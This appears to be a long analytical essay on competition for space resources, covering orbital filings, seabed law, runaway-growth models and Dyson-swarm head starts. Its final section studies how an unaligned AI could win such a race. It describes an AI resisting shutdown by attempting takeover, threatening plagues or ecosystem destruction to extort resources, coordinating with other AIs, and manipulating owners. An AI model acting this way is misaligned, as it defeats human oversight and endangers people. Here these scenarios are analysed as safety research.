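SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink internet service, has filed on a similar scale. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, sent the ITU filings for 30,000 more Starlink satellites. The FCC has been more cautious about approving them. Of the 29,988 second-generation satellites SpaceX requested, it authorised 7,500 in December 2022 and another 7,500 in January 2026. SpaceX must have half of these 15,000 working by December 2028 and the rest by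 December 2031. On 30 January 2026 the company applied for up to a million more satellites to serve as data centres in orbit, and asked the FCC to waive its deployment milestones for them. The FCC accepted the application for review a few days later.

SpaceX owes its lead in orbit more to its rockets than to its ITU filings. By the end of 2025 it had more than 9,000 working satellites, about two-thirds of all those in orbit. The ITU manages radio interference but does not allot altitudes, so a filing does not keep other operators' satellites out of an altitude range. Having several thousand satellites already there might keep them out, because a rival would have to keep dodging those satellites and would probably choose another altitude.

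### What crowding costs

Each new satellite makes a collision slightly more likely for all the others, and the debris from a collision can destroy more satellites. The company launching the satellite ignores most of this added risk. Suppose a satellite earns 12% of its cost each year and the owner needs 5% to pay for the capital. Companies will keep launching until the yearly chance of losing a satellite to a collision reaches 7%, at which point satellites no longer make a profit. Orbit becomes overcrowded in the same way as the fishing ground with too many boats, except that debris can stay in orbit for decades.

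In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (2020), Rao, Burgess and Kaffine combined a physical model of satellites and debris in low orbit with an economic model of companies' decisions to launch. They estimated that the industry's long-run value in 2040 would be about $600 billion if open access continued, and about $3 trillion if every operator paid a fee for each year that a satellite spent in orbit. On these figures, open access would waste about four-fifths of the industry's potential value.

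In one study's model, the best annual fee per satellite rises by 14% a year to about $235,000 in 2040, when a constellation of 10,000 would pay $2.35 billion a year. Removing debris can make matters worse, according to the same study, because cleaner orbits encourage more launches.

These numbers come from a model of many separate operators, and the industry has since become much more concentrated. A company that owns two-thirds of all satellites bears a large part of the collision risk it creates, so it has more reason to be careful than a company that owns ten. The cost of crowding may therefore be lower than the model predicts, but later entrants could still find the best altitudes full.

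### Claiming resources in space without claiming territory

In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed sovereignty over the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that this orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and so isn't part of outer space. The countries that operated satellites ignored the claim.

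Truman had made a similar claim to a resource next to his country's territory, and the principle became law around the world. But the United States could police its own shelf, while Colombia could not remove a satellite 36,000 km up. Truman's idea also had far more potential supporters, because any coastal state could gain from claiming its own shelf, while only a handful of countries lie on the equator.

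The United States has since taken an approach to space similar to that of its 1980 seabed law. A law passed in November 2015 lets American citizens own and sell whatever they extract from asteroids or other bodies in space, but states that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over those bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Defenders of these laws compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Critics reply that a company that removes everything useful from a place has in effect appropriated it.

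The Artemis Accords take the same view of extraction. The United States and seven other countries signed this set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond in 2020. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but not China or Russia. The Accords also provide for safety zones around operations, where others should give notice and coordinate before doing anything that might interfere. A zone must be reasonable in size and end when the operation does, and others keep their right of access.

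A safety zone could matter a great deal on the few ridges near the lunar south pole that get sunlight almost all the time, though on most of the Moon it would exclude nobody from anything important. A base on one of these ridges might run for decades, and its safety zone would last as long as the base. The Artemis Accords do not bind China, which has not signed them, so it could refuse to recognise such a zone or announce one of its own.

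### What the rules changed

Shelf rights ended the need for coastal states to hurry, since none can lose its shelf by waiting. The ITU's rules encourage satellite operators to hurry, because an early filing date is valuable and the milestones then force them to launch on a schedule. Milestones reduce hoarding, but they can also push companies to launch satellites before there are enough customers for them. On the deep seabed, the Authority's rules made little difference to timing while nobody could mine at a profit.

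The rules affected who won most strongly on the continental shelf, where a country's coastline mattered more than its navy or its drilling industry. The reserved areas gave Nauru and Tonga something a mining company needed, and Tonga also made money from its orbital positions. The rules have had little effect on who wins in low orbit, where the company with the cheapest rockets has most of the satellites. China will benefit from its filings only to the extent that it can launch satellites.

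Both regimes also replaced ownership of a place with a right to use it. A colonial power could keep land it did nothing with, but a seabed contractor has to hand back half its site, and an operator that launches too few satellites loses part of its entitlement. Latecomers therefore get another chance, but only at what the first arrivals leave unused.

The great powers accepted the rules that most helped weaker countries when doing so required little sacrifice. The United States and the Soviet Union both had long coastlines and gained a great deal from national zones. Nobody was mining nodules when states agreed on the reserved areas in 1982. SpaceX, the leading satellite operator, launched its first large batch of Starlink satellites in May 2019, six months before the ITU's members adopted the milestones, and has had little trouble with a rule that favors the fastest launcher.

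## How a lead becomes a share of space resources

Seabed nodules and orbital positions are a very small part of the resources that nobody yet controls. Most of the unclaimed energy in the solar system is sunlight that misses every planet. Any party that can build collectors in space can take some of it, so each party's share may depend on when it starts building and how fast its industry can grow.

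### How much sunlight misses the Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. A party that kept the whole Earth and got nothing else would have about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. If the 100 units in the 99-and-1 example stood for the sunlight that reaches Earth, there would be about 220 billion unclaimed units instead of 1,000.

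Capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output would provide about 2 million times the sunlight that Earth intercepts, or about 19 billion times the roughly 20 trillion watts people now use. Jordan Stone, in his essay on three stages of competition for the long-term future, gives the figure as 700 million times "more energy than Earth", which matches neither comparison. The error doesn't undermine his argument, because even 2 million times is enough to make everything on Earth look negligible.

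Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, although nobody could mine much of it while people live there.

### Davidson's growth equation

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very rapid AI progress. In his 2025 Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the others without attacking them. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

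Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output to build still more, so growth would keep speeding up. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

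He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01. At first, they grow at 2% and 1% a year.

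| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson only needs it to hold until the leader is far ahead. He estimates that this would require output to double every couple of years, and he thinks mature technology might allow it to double in weeks.

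### Why the leader needs half of world output

The table assumes the countries do not trade. If they do, they grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc three times as large, which would grow three times as fast at first. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. With that much, it could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, or trade only on terms that preserved its lead.

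Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73%. The American share itself could not rise eightfold from 25%, because it would exceed 100%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

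Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if a sudden break reduced every country's output to a third, the leader's share would stay the same, and with fast enough growth its output would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually.

A coalition that outgrew the other parties would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and that a national government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

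### Copying the leader

Davidson takes technology diffusion more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to make discoveries, but its rivals can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. If the leader sells access to an AI system, rivals can train their own systems on its answers. If it sells robots, they can take one apart to learn how it works. Even announcing a result can help rivals. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build when it showed that o1 did better the longer it worked on a problem.

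Trade would also spread the new industry around the world. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn the most by selling their services abroad. German workers might, for example, follow instructions from an American AI system to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop this spread. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their export controls on AI chips.

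The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how quickly technology would spread between countries. He argues that if AI made one country's progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of progress at the normal pace. Human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how the leader's products were made, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI systems too, which would speed up copying as much as invention.

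How much diffusion matters therefore depends on how far behind the rivals' AI is. If their AI lags by a few weeks, rivals can probably keep up by copying. If it lags by six months during a very fast period of progress, Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger. Davidson conceded that German companies relying on a Chinese system six months behind might well fail to catch up at that stage. He added that the leader would still need firms such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the leader's rival.

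### Proportional and winner-take-most claims

So far, the leader has outgrown its rivals without taking anything from the frontier. Unclaimed resources could add to its advantage in two ways.

Under proportional claims, each country takes space resources in proportion to the size of its economy, which leaves every country's share unchanged but makes it permanent. Suppose that better technology has given one country 90% of world output. Its share would otherwise fall to, say, 25% as it ran out of things to discover and the others caught up. If it takes 90% of the solar system's resources before that happens, it can keep roughly 90% of the total permanently, because copying its technology doesn't give its rivals any of the resources it holds.

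When claims are winner-take-most, the leader's share also grows. A country with 60% of world output might take more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson finds this outcome plausible but does not try to settle whether it would happen. It would require a decisiveness (m) of about 5.4 or more if effort were proportional to output.

The other countries might resist if they expected the leader to use its new resources to dominate them. Forethought suggests that the leader might be able to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. Effective deterrence would make such a promise easier to believe, since the leader would have good reason to keep it. Countries that felt safe at home might then compete less hard for resources in space.

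### What a head start is worth

Industry that can copy itself grows exponentially, because new factories build more factories. If two parties start with the same amount of industry and double it at the same pace, the one that starts first stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L is the head start and D is the doubling time. The table gives the result for a head start of one year.

| Doubling time | How far ahead the leader is | Leader's share of the frontier |
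|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

The last column assumes that each party claims resources in proportion to its industry until none are left, and that both can hold what they claim. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The follower stays a year behind, so if the frontier never ran out, it would always reach the leader's present size a year later. It ends up with a smaller share because the leader claims most of the frontier in the last few doublings before the resources run out.

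Shortening the head start also greatly reduces the leader's advantage. With a one-month doubling time, a twelve-month head start would put the leader ahead by a factor of 4,096. If rivals could copy the leader's methods in time to start only six months behind, the factor would be 64.

A head start can also make up for a small beginning. A newcomer with 1 unit of industry needs 6.6 doublings to match an incumbent that has 99 units and is not yet growing, and 9.8 doublings to get far enough ahead to take 90% of the frontier. The 9.8 doublings take nearly ten years if industry doubles every year, or nearly ten months if it doubles every month.

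Davidson did a similar calculation for a single AI company. The world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world. It would have to do this before it lost its monopoly on the best AI. Davidson first expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, which would be far too slow. He later decided faster doubling was more plausible, because the AI might improve a great deal before the company's rivals caught up. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

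### Taking Mercury apart

The doubling time in space might be quite different from that on Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked through a plan to take Mercury apart and use the material to build a Dyson swarm, a set of separate solar collectors surrounding the Sun.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. All the sunlight that reaches Earth would need about 330,000 years to supply that much energy, but the Sun's whole output would supply it in about 80 minutes. The plan therefore starts small. Machines mine the planet and launch material into space, where factories turn it into collectors, which send back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

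- the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes usable power
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material
- it takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them in orbit
- half of Mercury's material is suitable

Under these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, and they remove most of it in the last four years.

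Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies, not to make a forecast. This possibility makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation, including machines that copy themselves, and expect humans to develop it within the next few millennia.

Kokotajlo thinks the work could go much faster. A colony weighing a million tonnes and doubling every month could process all of Mercury in about four years, though he notes that this estimate ignores the need to get rid of heat.

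Heat is already a serious problem for the original plan. Removing Mercury over four years would take an average of about 1.4 × 10^22 watts for the launches alone, and the machines would use ten times that in total. If even a tenth of the total became heat there, the planet's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. Mining many asteroids at once would spread the heat over a larger surface.

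### Stone's first mover

Stone prefers asteroids for a different reason. He thinks nobody is likely to take Mercury apart, and that the asteroids contain more than enough material. He expects construction of a swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI becomes advanced enough, and to take between 20 and 60 years. His range for the construction time comes mostly from his own unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. When a reader questioned that range, he agreed that it was a subjective opinion.

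He points out that 99% of the mining in the Mercury plan happens in the last four years. The total mined therefore grows a hundredfold in that time, doubling about every seven months, so a one-year head start would put a builder ahead by a factor of about three. In Stone's own example, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years. Because of the same growth, a builder is more than 80% of the way through the schedule before it has 0.1% of the swarm.

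Stone also estimates the cost of catching up. After four years of growth, the first mover has about 80 times the collector area it started with, and after five years about 150 times. If the first mover began by investing $500 million, a rival that started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match its collector area. This assumes that the rival could build and launch that many collectors at once, which Stone thinks might be impossible.

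Being first does not secure sunlight as it can secure land, because a rival can put collectors closer to the Sun and shade those further out. At half the distance, sunlight is four times as intense, so the rival needs only a quarter of the collector area to catch the same amount. Stone expects a race inward until the collectors can no longer withstand the heat. A latecomer with better materials could then take the first mover's light, unless the first mover could deter it.

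### Would a rival wait, or fail to notice?

Kokotajlo agrees that a one-year delay would be decisive, so he doubts that any capable rival would wait that long. A party that could build self-copying industry in space could presumably also build it on Earth. Everyone with the technology would hurry to expand, just as no country today would choose to stop growing its economy for a century.

Stone replied that rivals might expand in the wrong place. A weaker party could invest in space while stronger ones concentrated on their economies or their security on Earth. This is possible, but the stronger parties would have to misjudge the value of space for some time. Rivals are more likely to fall behind in space because they cannot start expanding there than because they choose not to.

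Rivals might also fail to notice that the race has begun. Collectors only millimetres thick would be almost invisible from Earth when seen edge-on, and a builder could claim they were just powering an asteroid mine. Stone is only about 20% sure that anyone could get away with this, and he doesn't think it could last long. Collectors also give off heat, so a large group of them might show up in infrared telescopes.

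One reader of Stone's essay argued that secrecy was impossible for a more basic reason. Most of the necessary technology does not exist yet, and the separate groups working on parts of it are short of money. Developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide.

### Who is ahead in space now

The current state of the space industry supports that reader's point. *In Space Economy 2025* (Kulu, 2025) describes manufacturing in space as one of several industries still at an early stage. Even landing on the Moon remains difficult for private companies. Firefly succeeded, but both of Intuitive Machines' landers tipped over and both of ispace's attempts failed.

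The first large industry in space may be computing. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* explains that companies are interested in orbital data centres mainly because sunlight is stronger and more constant in orbit. These plans depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less, according to a related podcast, *Will we put data centers in space?*. At that price, launching one square kilometre of collectors as heavy as those in the Mercury plan would cost about $390 million. Sending them beyond Earth orbit would cost more, and nobody yet knows how to build the self-copying machines that would be needed there.

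The United States is far ahead in launching payload into space. SpaceX carries nearly 80% of it, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). In a Forethought podcast released in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, who had studied space expansion there, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. This lead in launch capacity makes a long head start more believable, because a rival without rockets cannot begin straight away even if it wants to.

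Davidson and Parrack also discussed several advantages of industrialising the solar system first. Good orbits are limited, and a party that launches more often has more chances to test and improve its designs. It also gets a lead in space robotics. Once it can make equipment from material already in space, it no longer has to launch all of that mass from Earth, while a latecomer still does. They considered whether such a lead could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Except for the good orbits, a rival could eventually match these advantages, so they matter most if space resources are claimed quickly.

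A leader might also try to hold its rivals back by filling low orbits with debris after it has left Earth. Fin Moorhouse examined this tactic in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* and doubts that it would trap anyone for long. In the comments on *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, he called it somewhat more likely that a first mover would use debris to make catching up more expensive.

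### How much space adds to growth on Earth

Davidson suspects that the contest will be decided before countries need resources from space. The Earth intercepts nearly 9,000 times as much solar energy as people use, so an economy could double about 13 times before it needed sunlight from elsewhere. In the example with two countries, the larger one went from 67% to 98% of their combined output in fewer than six doublings. If it could do that on Earth, it would already dominate by the time it started claiming space resources, and those claims would only make its dominance permanent.

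That example leaves out trade and diffusion, which could keep several parties roughly level on Earth. They would then enter space with most of the growth still ahead of them, since the Sun's total output is 31 doublings more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. A party that got even a few doublings ahead near the end could take most of the total. Stone guesses that competition on Earth will settle about 70% of who controls the long-term future, and that the race for the Sun's energy will settle nearly all the rest.

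## Whether an unaligned AI could win the race

An unaligned AI's chances in a race for space resources would depend on its head start and doubling time, just as a country's would. It might still do better than a country of the same size, because it could have different goals and be willing to make different sacrifices.

In the first case, the AI has no such advantage. It controls 1 unit of resources and humans control 99. Humans have aligned AI systems that are just as capable, and everyone invests everything from the same day. The AI then ends up with 1% of the frontier, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts.

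In Christiano's argument, humans would keep their share because aligned systems would use the same methods for finding good plans as the unaligned AI, and so would find equally good plans on their own. They would not need to watch the AI and then imitate it, which a commenter on Christiano's essay compared to a duel in which one cowboy realises too late that the winning strategy was to shoot first.

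The assumption requires humans to know how to align very capable systems, and Christiano thinks it is most likely to fail because they don't. For example, if every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

Most of the other problems on his list would remain even after humans had learned to align AI. Some cause a one-time loss, which divides human effort by a fixed number. Others make human industry expand more slowly than the AI's, so the loss grows over time. A side that starts with 99% can absorb a large one-time loss, but a growing loss will wipe out any majority if the race lasts long enough.

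### Spending on the present

People spend most of their income on their own lives, while an AI that cared only about the distant future could invest everything. Suppose the AI invests its whole unit in the frontier and humans invest a tenth of their 99 units, or 9.9. At a decisiveness of m = 1, the AI gets 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the frontier. That is about nine times its share in the symmetric case, but humans still get 91%.

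Christiano thought that caring more about the long term might give an AI a one-time advantage. Whether he is right depends on how humans invest. Suppose humans own 99 units of industry and the AI owns one, each unit earns 20% a year, and the AI reinvests all its income. If humans set aside 9.9 units and reinvest everything those units earn, this fund stays 9.9 times as large as the AI's industry. If they instead consume nine-tenths of each year's income from all 99 units, their industry grows by only 2% a year. The AI then catches up in 28 years, and after 42 years its industry is nine times as large as theirs.

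Humans could avoid this without living poorly. An economy that captured even a tiny part of the Sun's output could give everyone far more than they have today and still reinvest nearly all its income. The danger is that people would raise their spending as fast as their income grew.

Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of the future's value, if on reflection they would wish they had cared about it more. Christiano replied that he worried about this too, especially about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Handing over resources would do more damage than failing to invest them. If humans gave the AI 20 of their 99 units and invested a tenth of the rest, the AI would put in 21 units against their 7.9 and get 73% of the frontier.

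### One humanity or 99 groups

Whether humans work together has made no difference so far, because at m = 1 each party's share depends only on its part of the total effort, but it matters a great deal at other levels of decisiveness. The table keeps the AI's investment at 1 unit and the total human investment at 9.9 units. In the last column, the human investment comes from 99 groups acting separately, each of which has one unit and invests a tenth of it.

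| Decisiveness (m) | AI's share if humans act as one | AI's share if humans act as 99 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 3% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 91% |

At m = 2, each party's share is proportional to the square of its effort. If humans unite, their effort of 9.9 counts for about 98, against the AI's 1. If they compete as 99 separate groups, each group's effort of 0.1 counts for 0.01. Together the groups count for 0.99, so the AI gets about half of the frontier.

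Human unity can therefore matter more than the total resources humans hold. Suppose there were 198 separate groups instead of 99, so that humans had twice the resources. At m = 2, the AI would still get 34%. If humans had only 49.5 units but acted as a single group, the AI would get 4%.

Humans could get most of this benefit without a single government. They would start to lose it if they split into groups much smaller than the AI. At m = 2, the AI gets about 2% against two equal human blocs and 9% against ten. With ten blocs, each bloc invests 0.99 units, nearly as much as the AI.

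Trade could also make up for political division. Economies of scale often make contests decisive, and a hundred small groups can share them by buying launches from the same company. But that company might find it profitable to sell launches to the AI too.

AIs may unite more easily than humans, since copies of one system could share a goal and have good reason to trust each other. Even separate systems might act together. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) argued that many AI systems could turn against humans at about the same time, with much the same effect as if they had plotted together.

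But systems from different companies could have different goals. If ten unaligned AIs with a tenth of a unit each competed separately against the 99 human groups, together they would get only 9% at m = 2, whereas a single AI with the whole unit would get 50%.

Division among humans causes a one-time loss if it only makes their effort less effective, but a growing loss if groups spend their income on racing or arming against each other. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise they could make changes that everyone preferred. One critic replied that coordination might stay hard, especially across great distances. Even if Christiano is right, the groups might not agree until the AI had claimed most of the frontier.

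### Scruples and laws

Humans might refuse to gain resources by lying, stealing or causing suffering. For example, they might refuse to fill a factory in space with digital minds that suffered, even if that were the quickest way to run it. Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might even choose such a method so that humans could not copy it, though Christiano was not sure this was possible.

If humans refuse to use a cruel but faster way to grow industry, they will lose ground to an unaligned AI that uses it, though perhaps slowly. For example, the AI might start with 1% of all industry and humans with 99%. If the AI's industry doubled every 11 months and human industry every 12, the AI would need 73 years to catch up, and the race might be over by then. If the AI's industry doubled every 6 months, it would catch up in less than seven years.

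Refusing to use a particular resource is a one-time loss, because it reduces what a side can gain without slowing its growth. A commenter on *On eating the sun* thought that humans would probably not dismantle the Sun if they stayed in power, since most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. But to preserve a resource during a race, humans would also have to stop the AI from taking it.

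Aligned AI would also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the people and companies controlling such a system are legally liable for what it does. A system built to stop a hostile AI therefore could not effectively operate outside the law, even if the hostile AI did.

In space, humans are more likely to be delayed by permits than banned outright, because no treaty forbids collecting sunlight. The FCC, for example, has approved SpaceX's satellites only in stages. If industry doubles every year, each year humans wait for permission halves the size of their industry relative to that of an AI that does not wait. Governments could end the delay by changing their rules, and they would have a strong reason to do so once they noticed that a rival was building in space.

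### Time to deliberate

People may also want to decide what space is for before they settle it. This need not slow them much, since flexible influence is meant to let them claim resources first and decide on their use later. But some people would regard sending self-copying machines across the solar system as an irreversible decision in itself.

Christiano thought that timing had little effect on the total resources available. Settling space faster would give access to more resources, he wrote, but astronomical events take "millions of millennia" and human decisions change the schedule only by decades. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, so waiting ten years wastes about two billionths of its remaining output.

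Christiano is right about how much there is to divide, since ten years is a tiny fraction of the Sun's lifetime. In a race, however, a side that starts later than its rival can lose most of the resources. Suppose that humans leave their 99 units idle for ten years while the AI doubles its 1 unit every year. When humans start, the AI has 1,024 units. If both sides then grow equally fast and claim resources in proportion to their size, the AI gets 91% of the frontier.

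Humans could avoid most of this by letting a small part of their industry grow while they deliberated. The table shows the AI's share of the frontier if some of the 99 human units start doubling on the same day as the AI's and the others wait ten years.

| Human units growing from the start | AI's share of the frontier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 9% |

How much humans lose by delaying also depends on the doubling time. If the AI's industry took ten years to double, it would have only 2 units when humans started, and it would get about 2% of the frontier even if all the human units had been idle. If both sides waited, neither would fall behind, so each would lose very little, provided it could be sure that the other was also waiting.

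### Recklessness

An AI might take risks that humans would not. Suppose a dangerous way of building doubles industry every six months instead of every year, but carries a 10% chance each year of destroying everything the builder has. An AI that started with 1 unit and used this method for ten years would have a 35% chance of surviving. If it survived, it would have about ten times as much industry as humans who had started with 99 units and built safely, and would get 91% of the frontier. Its expected share would be 32%, compared with 1% if it had built safely too.

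The same gamble makes no sense for humans, who already expect 99% of the frontier. They could gain at most the remaining 1%, and they would have a 65% chance of losing everything. The AI, as the minority, therefore has more reason to gamble even if both sides care equally about the future. Its advantage keeps growing for as long as it can repeat the gamble and survive.

An AI that expects humans to shut it down has even less to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that such a system might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. This could help humans, because some AIs would attempt a takeover while still too weak to succeed, giving humans a warning.

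Some risks threaten everyone, not just the party that takes them. Christiano did not think accidental extinction was a big part of the problem, because he thought it would be much easier to kill everyone on purpose. Dai answered that some people want to kill everyone and could build AI systems to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage over those who want to live in it.

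### Dependence on a living Earth

People need breathable air, food and a tolerable climate, so humans can't turn the whole Earth into factories. In the long run, this is a small one-time loss, because almost all sunlight misses the Earth. The loss could be larger early in the race, when nearly all human industry is still on Earth and has to limit its pollution and waste heat.

Humans' need for a living Earth also gives a rival something to threaten. Christiano's example is an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. He adds that humans could have the advantage instead, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure.

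In a related example, an AI with 1% of resources threatens to destroy the world unless the majority, who hold the other 99%, agree to an even split. The majority can't copy this strategy, because they don't want to destroy the world. If they gave in, a single threat could raise the AI's share from 1% to 50%. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

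People are also vulnerable to persuasion. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by cutting off most contact with the outside world, but few would want to live that way.

### What favours humans

The 99-to-1 majority gives humans a lead of 6.6 doublings. If they invest only a tenth of what they hold, they lose 3.3 of those doublings. If industry doubles once a year and m = 1, they could then start about three years late and still get half of the frontier. A few moderate handicaps can together use up the lead quickly, even if none would do so alone.

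Instead of copying the AI, humans can obstruct it by refusing to sell it chips, electricity or launches. Mutual deterrence is assumed to protect the AI's 1 unit from attack, but it does not oblige anyone to trade with the AI. Truman made a French army withdraw in 1945 by stopping its supplies, and an AI without its own rockets would be vulnerable in a similar way. In the 99-group case, this would work only if every group with something useful to sell refused.

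This kind of pressure works only while the AI depends on human industry. In his 2023 talk, Christiano described a world in which AI systems could take over because they ran factories and data centres, wrote most computer code and did most of the work of monitoring each other. He expected even good futures to reach a point where AI systems could take over if they all acted together, but in those futures people would wait to reach it until they were confident that the systems would not try.

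He thought that humans would probably have been all right even if every deep learning system in early 2023 had turned against them at once. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his answer is no longer very reassuring. In 2026, AI systems still run on chips and electricity that people supply, and nobody has built the self-copying machines that would let an AI expand in space without human help. An AI that escaped its owners' control today might obtain money or computers, but it would not have its own industry.

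### Dai's and Byrnes's objections

Wei Dai doubted that an aligned AI could match an unaligned one even if both were equally intelligent. Christiano wants aligned AI to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and leaves its users in control. Dai thought such a system would depend on its users to know which resources were worth having. If they did not realise that a strategic location or a technology that takes a long time to develop would be valuable later, their AI might not acquire it in time. An unaligned AI could plan directly for its distant goal.

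He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human player may understand that the AI is getting better positions, but he can't stop it unless he hands every decision to an AI of his own that simply plays to win.

Christiano replied that users would not have to identify the right resources themselves. If they expected the resources rivals were gathering to be more useful than those their own AI was gathering, their AI would serve them better by doing what the rivals did. Even an AI that knew nothing about its user could look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. He admitted that he might be skipping steps, and the two did not reach agreement.

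Dai's objection is probably weaker at the start of a race for space than later on. Launch capacity, raw materials and solar collectors would obviously be useful, so humans would not need a superhuman plan to begin acquiring them. As plans became harder to follow, people would have to let their AI make more of the decisions and might not be able to tell whether they still controlled the results. If that made them hold their AI back, their loss would grow over time.

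Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepted that humans would keep their share if the strategy-stealing assumption were true, but he thought it was "more-or-less totally false" and not worth more of people's time. He argued that an unaligned AI could cause wars, pandemics and food shortages that would hurt humans far more than anything similar would hurt the AI. Humans would also argue among themselves, obey laws and taboos, and lack a clear idea of what they were trying to achieve. Their AI systems might be less capable because of the measures that kept them safe, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax.

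Christiano had listed most of these problems himself. He still considered the assumption plausible enough to use as a default, but acknowledged that people might stop using it if they found enough ways for it to fail. Other readers defended it as a guide to what people need to fix before they can compete with an unaligned AI.

Wars and pandemics are attacks on what humans already hold, so they are not part of a race in which deterrence works. Byrnes's other points also apply to the frontier, and together they make an exact 99-to-1 outcome unlikely. But the assumption can be false without the AI winning. If humans invest a tenth of their resources and m = 1, they get 91% of the frontier instead of the predicted 99%.

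### Would Earth keep its sunlight?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that humans would keep even what they have now. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to the claim that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would give up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sunlight it could collect if it left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not necessarily spare the sunlight just because it easily could, as Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

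Yudkowsky does not think trade would save humans either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In his example, trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law assumes both countries continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, owners could send a horse to the glue factory if its work was worth less than its hay. An AI could likewise gain more by using the Earth's sunlight itself than by leaving it to people and buying what they made.

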